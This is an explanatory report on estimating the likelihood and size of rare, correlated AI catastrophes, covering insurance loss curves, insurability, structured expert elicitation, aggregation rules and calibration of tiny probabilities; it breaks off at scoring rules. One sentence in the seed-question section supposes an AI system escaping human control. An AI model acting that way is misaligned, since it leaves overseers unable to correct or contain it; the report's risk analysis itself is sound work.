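# Estimating the probability and size of rare, correlated AI catastrophes

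## The quantities being estimated

Estimating catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause very large losses, in money or in lives, and how large those losses could be. People have made similar estimates for hurricanes, nuclear reactors and data breaches for decades. AI is harder, mainly because there are almost no AI catastrophes on record to count. The quantity to estimate is the probability that AI causes more than a stated loss within a stated period. A "5% chance of an AI disaster" means very little without the size of the loss and the period.

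An insurer must hold capital beyond what it expects to pay out, so that it can survive a bad year. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, reproduces the legal rule, which sets this capital at the insurer's "Value-at-Risk" with 99.5% confidence over one year. This means the insurer must be able to absorb its losses in all but the worst one in two hundred years. An insurer that covers AI losses so has to know what size of loss it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding next year.

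AI regulators would use the same kind of figure differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which developers model the risks of their systems and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds that society has set beforehand. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces much the same comparison. But developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, and Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. This requirement reflects the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick gave safety engineers in 1981: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

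### Frequency, severity and the exceedance curve

Actuaries, who work out what insurance should cost, split the problem into frequency and severity. Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, and severity is the size of each loss. Average frequency times average severity gives the expected loss. If a firm's chatbot makes two costly errors a year, averaging $50,000 each, the firm's expected loss is $100,000 a year.

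Expected loss is enough to find the break-even price of a policy, but it doesn't show how losses are spread across years, which matters for catastrophes. Suppose one risk produces a thousand claims of $10,000 every year, and another produces a single loss of $1 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected loss of $10 million a year. An insurer can pay the small claims out of premiums, but it needs a billion dollars on hand for the large one, because that loss has a 1% chance of happening each year and the EU capital rule lets an insurer leave only a 0.5% chance uncovered. The second risk averages $10 million a year but never produces a $10 million loss in any single year. *Modeling Fundamentals* (Sly and Ma, 2013) explains that the average annual loss is a mean over many years, and that people confuse it with the loss to expect every year.

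The exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a year exceed a stated amount, separates the two cases. Calculating it for many amounts gives an exceedance curve, which falls as the amounts rise. Modellers often use the reciprocal of the annual probability, called the return period, so a loss with a 1% annual exceedance probability is a "100-year loss". The table shows five points on the curve of an imaginary insurer, using invented losses. The pairing of probabilities with return periods follows the convention in *Summary EP table*, part of the documentation from Verisk, a firm that sells catastrophe models.

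| Loss in a year | Exceedance probability | Return period | Chance of at least one such year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | 20 years | 40% |
| $60 million | 2% | 50 years | 18% |
| $150 million | 1% | 100 years | 10% |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 200 years | 5% |
| $550 million | 0.4% | 250 years | 4% |

The 1% row shows that next year's losses have a one in 100 chance of reaching $150 million or more. The chance that they fall between $60 million and $150 million is 2% minus 1%, or 1%. The EU capital rule corresponds to the $400 million row. The last column is 1 minus the chance of avoiding such a loss in all ten years, so for the 20-year loss it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A 100-year loss can happen next year and again the year after, and the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%.

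For hurricanes, modellers get the curve by simulation. In Verisk's description, they simulate ten thousand possible years, rank them by loss, and divide each rank by ten thousand. The 40th largest loss then has an exceedance probability of 0.4%, which makes it the 250-year loss. The ranking can use either the largest single event in each year (an "occurrence" curve) or the sum of all events in the year (an "aggregate" curve). Anyone quoting a figure for AI should say which, because one enormous failure and a series of moderate ones can add up to the same annual loss. Simulating the years is much harder than ranking them, and for hurricanes it relies on physics and a long record of storms. For AI, much of the corresponding work has yet to begin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no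 human oversight), calls on modelling firms and public authorities to start developing formal scenarios with loss estimates.

A curve also shows how much of the risk comes from the rarest, largest losses. Around 2012, AIR Worldwide's *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* gave an average annual loss of $59 billion for insured catastrophes worldwide, excluding terrorism, and a 1% aggregate loss of $206 billion, about three and a half times the average. For the imaginary billion-dollar risk above, the ratio is one hundred. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. Trout and colleagues see signs that losses from AI agents are developing a heavy tail, because the worst single incidents are growing more severe.

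### What ordinary insurance assumes

In the 1980s, the insurance theorist Baruch Berliner listed criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. The list is still used, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses it to six criteria. Some concern price or the policyholder's temptation to be careless. The two assumptions that matter most for estimation are that losses are largely independent of one another and that past loss rates persist.

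Independence means that a claim from one policyholder does not make a claim from another much more likely. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 client firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120 in nineteen years out of twenty, so the insurer can safely charge each firm a little over $10,000. With only 100 clients, it would expect one claim but might easily get none or three, a much larger variation relative to its income. This relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of policies, so an insurer with a hundred times as many clients has a tenth of the variation.

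If each firm's chance of a claim stays at 1% a year but a single cause triggers all the claims together, the insurer has, on average, ninety-nine years with no claims and one year with 10,000, when it owes $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million a year and each policy on its own looks as safe as before, but adding clients now makes the bad year worse. A common shock is a single event that causes losses for many parties at once, and accumulation risk is an insurer's exposure to a common shock that triggers claims on many of its policies. For AI, the obvious candidate for a common shock is a failure at one of the few foundation model providers, the companies whose general-purpose models many other firms build on.

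Pooling can fail even when losses are independent, if the tail is heavy enough. Trout and colleagues point out that when a single loss can dwarf everything else an insurer covers, each extra policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

Insurers rely on the assumption that past rates persist when they set prices. If 1% of firms had a claim in each of the last ten years, the insurer takes 1% as its base rate, meaning how often such events have happened per unit of time or exposure, and charges for next year accordingly. Trout and colleagues require only that loss distributions be stable or change gradually. They argue that AI agents don't meet this condition, because the length of task that an agent can finish without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, an insurer who signs an annual policy in January is covering agents that can carry out tasks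 about eight times as long by December. Losses may not rise, since reliability may improve too, but the insurer can't tell from last year's claims which way the rate has moved.

Insurers often combine the two assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could regulate advanced AI, counts having many "independent and identically distributed" exposure units, meaning separate draws from one unchanging source, as a mark of insurability. Touzet and colleagues give an example where both assumptions fail, in which an AI model screens a company's email for phishing. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so each attack depends on earlier ones and the odds of success change. An analyst who treats every attack as an independent draw with the same odds will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

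No line of insurance fully meets these conditions. One hailstorm can dent thousands of cars, and accident rates change as roads and vehicles do. Insurers tolerate these departures because they are modest and can be measured from long records. *AI Insurability* (Eling, Jia and Wang, 2025) applies Berliner's criteria to generative AI and finds that losses are hard to predict and potentially severe, and that historical data are scarce. The departures could therefore be large, and insurers have little data with which to measure them.

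### Chance, and ignorance of the rate

Even if we knew that a particular AI failure happens on average once in a hundred years, whether it happens next year would still be a matter of chance. The exceedance table deals with this kind of uncertainty. In practice, nobody knows the rate. Risk analysts call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. In AI, Touzet and colleagues attribute it to the lack of historical data, to outside researchers' poor access to the systems, and to training, which fits a model's internal workings to data and so leaves engineers with no blueprint from which to predict how it will behave.

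Early estimates of how often nuclear reactors would have serious incidents differed by a factor of 50. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers put the rate at roughly one in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report of the period put it at one in 20,000. A fleet of a hundred reactors would have an incident every four years at the first rate and every two centuries at the second. A later study found that the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues take this as encouragement that insurers can rate a new technology on thin data. That may be right, but this is one success picked out with hindsight, and people at the time had little evidence for choosing between the two numbers. Someone who gave the two even odds would have expected a rate of about one in 780, close to half the insurers' rate, because the government's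 figure adds almost nothing to the average. When estimates differ by large factors, the average depends mostly on how much credence the highest one gets.

Pooling clients does not reduce the error from a wrong estimate of the claim rate. If an insurer with 10,000 clients estimates a yearly rate of 1% and the true rate is 3%, it will receive about 300 claims instead of the 100 it expected, and every premium will be too low at the same time. If the insurer had allowed only for chance, it would have considered 300 claims practically impossible, because it would have expected the yearly total to differ from 100 by typically about ten.

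Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from too small a sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from approximation error, which comes from using a model of the wrong form. An insurer could collect claims for decades and still misestimate its risk if its model treated losses from a common shock as independent.

When there are too few past events to estimate a probability by counting, people have to estimate it by judgement. These judgements are usually tested for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so a single event happening after someone gave it a 10% chance doesn't prove they made a mistake. Good calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of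 days, a forecaster who gives every day a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### Three events that share the word "catastrophe"

Insurers use "catastrophic risk" for rare losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues note in their glossary that many people in AI policy use the same term for what the glossary calls "societal-scale risk", which starts at $50 billion as a rule of thumb. An underwriter and a policy researcher could therefore both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year but have in mind losses that differ a hundredfold.

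Estimates for AI concern events of three very different sizes. The smallest is an insured loss in the billions of dollars, which counts only what insurers pay. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of all losses from cyber incidents, so $2 billion of insured losses would correspond to between $20 billion and $200 billion of total damage. They also cite estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world, caused tens of billions of dollars of total damage in the United States.

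A commonly used middle size comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel of AI experts and other forecasters about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Because either threshold is enough, an event can reach the middle size without reaching the smallest. One airliner crash could pass the death threshold while costing insurers well under a billion dollars. A $5 billion insurance loss with no deaths might pass neither threshold.

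The institute also asked the same panel about the largest event, a catastrophe linked to AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the 50 deaths in the middle-sized event. For comparison, COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, and Trout and colleagues put its cost to the United States at around $20 trillion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to judge catastrophes using other thresholds, for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

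An estimate for one of these events cannot be used as an estimate for another. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by the end of 2050. For the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Deriving one estimate from the other would require knowing how fast the probability falls as the harm grows, which can't be measured from past AI losses because none has come near the upper end.

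The periods differ too. An insurer setting capital needs a figure for next year, while the 62% covers about twenty-four and a half years from the date of the survey. At a constant rate, that is about 4% a year, or a return period of around 25 years, but a constant rate is one of the assumptions that AI puts in doubt.

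## How expert judgements are collected and combined

The average of several experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe depends on how the question is worded, who speaks first and which kind of average the organiser uses. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities, designed to reduce the effect of known biases. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a survey of the field, lists four prominent procedures for groups: IDEA, Delphi, the Sheffield protocol and Cooke's protocol. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in whether a formula or the group produces the final answer.

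### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four steps, "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for better judgements about biosecurity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows it to estimate how much AI helps cyberattackers.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend recruiting ten to twenty people with varied backgrounds. The main requirement is that they understand the questions, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. Each expert first investigates alone. They may read anything and consult anyone outside the panel, but they may not discuss the questions with each other. They then answer each question in four steps:

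1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

An expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it, so later answers stay too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about what could produce them.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organiser rescales their intervals to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, before comparing them. Suppose an expert estimates how many hours the longest outage at a large AI provider will last next year. The expert gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 50 and a best guess of 20, and is 50% confident that the interval contains the true value. To get an 80% interval, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, or 1.6. The lower distance grows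 from 10 hours to 16 and the upper one from 30 to 48, so the interval runs from 4 to 68 hours. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence, which is a reason not to ask for an 80% interval directly.

Experts estimating the probability of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2030, skip the fourth step. They give a lowest, highest and best probability, but don't rate their confidence in these estimates, which are already degrees of confidence.

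The organiser then shows the panel everyone's answers under codenames, and a facilitator asks the experts with the highest and lowest answers for their reasons. The discussion exposes different readings of the question and lets experts share evidence, but the experts don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser separately averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values.

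The guide gives an example in which a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining expert's very high estimate raised the average to 10.16. Three experts changed their estimates after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole procedure with 76 participants and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. A group's combined judgement was almost always better than those of individuals. Some of the improvement between rounds came from catching simple mistakes. For example, one participant corrected an answer about starfish from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion. The questions covered quantities that agencies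 measure routinely, and nearly all the answers were known within about six months. A panel on AI catastrophes can catch its mistakes in the same way, but its members may never learn whether their second estimates were better than their first.

### Delphi and SHELF

Delphi is older than IDEA and keeps the experts further apart. They give their estimates, the organiser circulates the results without names, and they revise over several rounds, often without meeting. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) explain that this is meant to avoid the problems of open groups, where forceful people can dominate, some members can conceal their views, and the group can end up more extreme or more confident than its members were. With anonymity, experts have to explain their views and can't rely on their reputation. IDEA is a modified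 Delphi with one open discussion between two private rounds.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group agrees on one probability distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. A facilitator trains the experts in probability with a practice problem, then asks them to declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they rely on. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes a variant in which experts build a histogram by placing chips in bins. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group, which discusses them and settles on one. The facilitator then tells the group what its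 curve implies, for instance a 5% chance of a loss above $2 billion, and the group adjusts the curve if that looks wrong.

Experts who disagree strongly won't all adopt one view after an afternoon of discussion. Under the SHELF protocol, they therefore try to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. They can do this without giving up their own opinions.

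Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with Cooke's method and with a plain average, using a panel that was planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but this was one panel on one medical topic. On AI, one expert may say 10% and another 0.01%, and an agreed figure could hide the most useful finding, that there are two camps. Williams and colleagues suggest that a group that can't agree could produce two distributions, which the analyst uses separately or combines by formula.

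### Cooke's Classical Model

IDEA usually gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which the organiser knows the answers to but the experts don't. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the organiser of a steel industry study might ask experts what fraction of American pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period.

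For each seed question, the expert states three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is calibrated. Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and the truth falls in the bins as follows.

| Where the truth falls | Expected share (p) | Actual share (s) | Actual number | s × ln(s/p) |
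|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0.277 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 45% | 30% | 6 | −0.122 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 45% | 30% | 6 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% value | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0.277 |

The expert is overconfident, because 8 of the 20 true answers fall outside intervals that should miss only 2. To measure how bad this is, the method adds up the last column, which gives 0.311, and multiplies by twice the number of seeds. In symbols, with N seeds:

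T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p) = 2 × 20 × 0.311 ≈ 12.4

If the actual shares matched the expected ones exactly, T would be zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It is calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. A T of 12.4 gives a score of about 0.006.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the method also scores information, which is higher for narrower intervals. For each seed question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, extends it by 10% at each end, and measures how far the expert's distribution departs from an even spread over the extended range. If that extended range is 0 to 100, an expert whose three values are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, one who gives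 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and calibration usually has the larger effect. If the expert in the table has an information score of 2, their product is 0.012. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 has a product of 0.5, and so gets about 98% of the weight despite having half the information score.

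Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. In the standard procedure, the analyst scores the weighted combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the best score (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). This kind of weighting often leaves a single expert with all the weight (*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, 2023), so a client may unknowingly be getting one person's opinion instead of a panel's.

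### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Early tests compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions that had been used to set the performance weights. Critics objected that this favours performance weights, since they were already tuned to those answers. Later tests used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the combined judgements.

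Findings on whether performance weights improve group judgements are mixed. In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as showing that they do. Williams and colleagues describe less favourable results. Clemen found in 2008 that the Classical Model's performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights, and Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two performed about equally well.

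Calleo's simulations suggest one reason for the disagreement. When simulated experts answered new questions, weights without a cut-off gave errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights did. The standard version, which uses an optimised cut-off, did little or no better than equal weights because it gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. Real experts may not behave like simulated ones, but the result fits the general finding that combining several people's judgements usually works better than relying on one person's.

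The small number of seed questions limits all these tests. The median study among the 45 published studies that Calleo reanalysed had only ten. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Calleo's main result, from October 2026, is that even the seeds an expert does answer often provide less evidence than the chi-square calculation assumes, because it treats them as independent. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds asked how many terrorist attacks different regions of the world had in 2016. If attacks surged worldwide that year for a reason nobody foresaw, a well-calibrated expert's estimates would be too low on most of the eight. The method would count these as separate errors, even though they had the same cause.

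In simulations with 100 strongly dependent seeds, the usual calculation gave a score below 0.05 to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5%. Those 100 seeds were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind hardly helps. Calleo shows that if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

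Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real studies, and found that sets of 21, 18 and 20 seeds were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent seeds. These estimates vary with how the analyst models the dependence. For the 20-seed study, on oil and economic growth, other reasonable modelling choices gave 8 to 14. If the 20 seeds in the table above were equivalent to 11 independent ones, T would fall from 12.4 to about 6.8 and the calibration score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.08, so an analyst using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would no longer reject the expert.

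The correction didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse, because the experts who scored low without it were mostly bad forecasters. It mainly changes how strongly a low score suggests that an expert is bad. Calleo also points out a weakness in the later tests of performance weights. If the seeds share a cause, splitting them at random puts the same surprise in both halves, so an expert who happened to be right about it will look good in both.

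### Averages of estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Questions about AI catastrophes usually have yes-or-no answers, so each expert gives a single probability and the organiser has to combine them. The choice of average can matter more than any choice of weights, for example if five experts put the chance of a $10 billion loss from an AI failure next year at one in a million, one in 10,000, 1%, 5% and 20%.

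The mean of the five probabilities is 5.2% and the median is 1%. The organiser can also use the geometric mean of odds, which involves converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability. This gives 0.17%. If the insurer had to pay the whole loss, its expected cost would be $520 million a year using the mean, $100 million using the median and $17 million using the geometric mean of odds.

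| Rule | Original estimates | If "one in a million" becomes one in a billion | If "20%" becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.24% |

The highest estimate largely determines the mean, as it did with the two reactor estimates in the previous section. The lowest estimate has a large effect on the geometric mean of odds, and a single expert who answers zero makes the result zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. The 62% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported is a median, so it would be the same whether the most worried experts said 70% or 99%. But the median can be unstable when a panel splits into camps. If the expert who said 1% left, the two middle estimates would be 0.01% and 5%.

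Each rule has an argument for it. If one of the five experts has the right probability and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct answer. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the mean. If a safety test persuades all five experts to halve their odds, the combined odds also halve, which isn't generally true of the mean. For a yes-or-no event, the geometric mean of odds is the same as equal-weight "logarithmic pooling", one of the two standard formulas that Dong and colleagues give (the other, linear pooling, is the mean). The median reduces the effect of typing errors and of answers from people who haven't understood the question.

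For an insurer deciding how much capital to hold, the mean seems the safest of the three rules. With five experts, it can't fall below a fifth of the highest estimate. Under the geometric mean of odds, one expert who is almost certain that nothing will happen can outweigh several who give high estimates. If the organiser publishes all five estimates, as Hemming and colleagues recommend, readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

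A similar problem arises when experts estimate the size of a loss. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a provider's failure would cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, and another is 90% sure that it would cost between $8 billion and $10 billion. Averaging the ends of the intervals, as IDEA does, gives $4.5 billion to $6.5 billion, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives nearly a 50% chance of a loss above $8 billion. The IDEA guide recommends averaging the ends because this is simple, but notes that the method did worse in large tests than combining whole distributions.

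### Why experts are not independent witnesses

If twenty experts each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent witnesses, because the experts may all have taken the figure from the same source. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* points out that the Classical Model and the standard use of IDEA both assume independent judgements.

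Averaging experts' judgements helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, averaging n judgements divides the variance of the error by n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, twenty experts reduce the variance only as much as 1.9 independent ones would, and a thousand experts no more than two would. Adding people from the same background therefore does little good. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* treats diverse groups as best practice because their members bring different perspectives.

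People who study AI risk read the same papers, follow the same benchmark results and know the same few arguments. If one of those arguments is wrong, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. After a panel has talked for a week, agreement between its members also partly reflects what they said to each other, so an analyst can't count it as independent confirmation.

Anchors are another shared influence. An organiser who gives every expert a list of earlier estimates, most of them 5%, is likely to get answers near 5%. To avoid this, Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background information until after the first round. This works well for estimates about starfish on a particular reef, where few people have seen a previous estimate, but it can't do much about published probabilities of an AI catastrophe that most of the panel has known for years.

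Self-selection can distort the result more than anything else. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 800 put it at 0.1%. The median is 0.1%. If half of the worried researchers answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the survey collects 100 answers of 10% and 80 of 0.1%, and the median becomes 10%. Response rates like these are realistic. In the reef study, 76 of the 305 people invited completed the first round.

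Selection also happens before any survey, because people who think advanced AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. A panel of AI safety specialists will therefore probably lean towards high estimates, while a panel of engineers who build AI products may lean the other way. Asking experts to nominate colleagues doesn't solve this, because people nominate those they know. In the reef study, participants nominated 85 men and only 37 women as experts. The researchers found no clear link between participants' professional or demographic details and how well they did.

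### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

Performance weights could help with some of this, since a good score on seed questions doesn't depend on an expert's reputation or camp. But the seed questions have to test the kind of knowledge the main question requires. Williams and colleagues relay the advice that questions from the experts' own field are better than questions from a neighbouring one, and that predictions are better than questions about the past.

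For AI, this advice suggests asking questions about the coming year, such as what benchmark scores will be, how many firms will use AI agents or how many incidents will be reported. But the organiser has to wait for the answers, and meanwhile the systems that the panel was asked about go out of date. Some answers never arrive, as with one of the 14 reef questions, which had no usable result because the agency changed how it collected the data. The answers are also likely to be correlated. Nearly all of them depend on how fast AI progresses, so an expert who guessed the pace correctly would do well on most of the questions, and twenty seed questions might be only as informative as a handful of independent ones.

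Questions about actual harm would be more relevant, but Murray and colleagues note that there is very little data on harm directly linked to AI. Organisers could instead ask about related events, such as how long past cloud outages lasted, what share of the losses insurers paid, or how many companies a faulty software update disabled. These are reasonable seed questions for an insured loss in the billions, because an AI failure could spread through the same contracts and dependencies. An expert who is well calibrated on them probably knows something useful about the main question.

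No comparable seed questions exist for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. An organiser could ask about past pandemics and wars, or about near-term AI progress, but an expert could do well on both and still have no idea whether an AI system could escape human control. Good scores would show that the expert knows how wide to make an interval for an ordinary quantity. Estimating the probability of one unprecedented event is a different task, and weights based on the seed questions would apply to it only if experts who are good at one task are also good at the other, which nobody has been able to test.

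## Why very small probabilities are hard to state and to check

Even an AI expert may have no stable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a pattern psychologists have known about since the 1970s. People usually ignore very unlikely events and act as if their probability were zero, but when asked to think about one, they treat it as much more likely than it is. An insurer that has never considered a failure at an AI provider will therefore charge nothing for that risk, while a panel that discusses the same failure for a week may well rate its probability too high.

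Percentages also make very small probabilities harder to state. People mostly see them used for events that could easily happen, like rain or an election result, and someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest answer available. If they believe the chance is one in a million, they have overstated it by a factor of 10,000. Averaging doesn't cancel out these errors, because nobody can answer below 0%. If 95 people out of 100 answer one in a million and the other five answer 1%, the mean is about 0.05%, which is 500 times what nearly everyone believes.

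People's answers to such questions vary enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Much of that range must be real disagreement, but two experts who both think extinction is "extremely unlikely" could write numbers thousands of times apart even if they hold the same beliefs about the world.

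### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute learned how much the answer format can matter when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of several disasters by 2100, as percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first showed people ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). For each disaster, they then chose X to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance".

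| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed both the format and the list of examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone who has just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president may pick a number near that for anything that seems even less likely. To separate the two effects, the institute could give some people the same examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower answers are better. Most respondents had probably never thought about the probability of extinction and wrote a number that suited the format.

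The format may influence experts less, because most of those in the tournament already had views on these risks. It may also have less effect on the other main group, superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments and are used to converting between percentages and odds. But the follow-up survey covered only the public, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If an expert wrote 3% in one format and 0.3% in the other, the shift would be tiny compared with the public's, but it would still change an insurer's expected cost tenfold.

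According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, regulators should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because someone who means 0.000001% is much more likely to write 0.001% than the reverse. If he is right, the stated figures are already too high on average, and rounding them up makes them less accurate.

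### A thousand questions and no events

For ordinary forecasts, an organiser can find such errors by counting outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 independent questions, and 0.1% is the true probability for each. On average, one of the events will happen. The chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table compares these figures with those for true probabilities ten times lower and ten times higher.

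| True probability of each event | No events in 1,000 | One event | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 99.95% |

A thousand questions are enough to show that a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong when the truth is 1%. It is hard to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% with that many, because seeing no events is only about two and a half times as likely under the lower figure. Telling those two apart would take closer to ten thousand questions, and checking a claim of one in a million would take millions.

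Nobody has close to a thousand independent questions about AI catastrophes. The institute's tournament had 172 questions across all subjects, and three years later only 38 had answers. Questions about AI also tend to share causes, so a thousand of them, like seed questions, could provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

Forecasts of the size of a loss have a similar weakness. An insurer's losses might exceed its stated 95% value in about 5% of years, as they should, even though its model is badly wrong about how far they exceed it. The size of that excess determines whether the insurer survives. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for extreme outcomes. It offers new tests for the tail but notes that no methods yet exist for correcting a tail that fails them.

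### What a tenfold error costs under two scoring rules

Organisers score forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The two best known are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some authors double it.) The log penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

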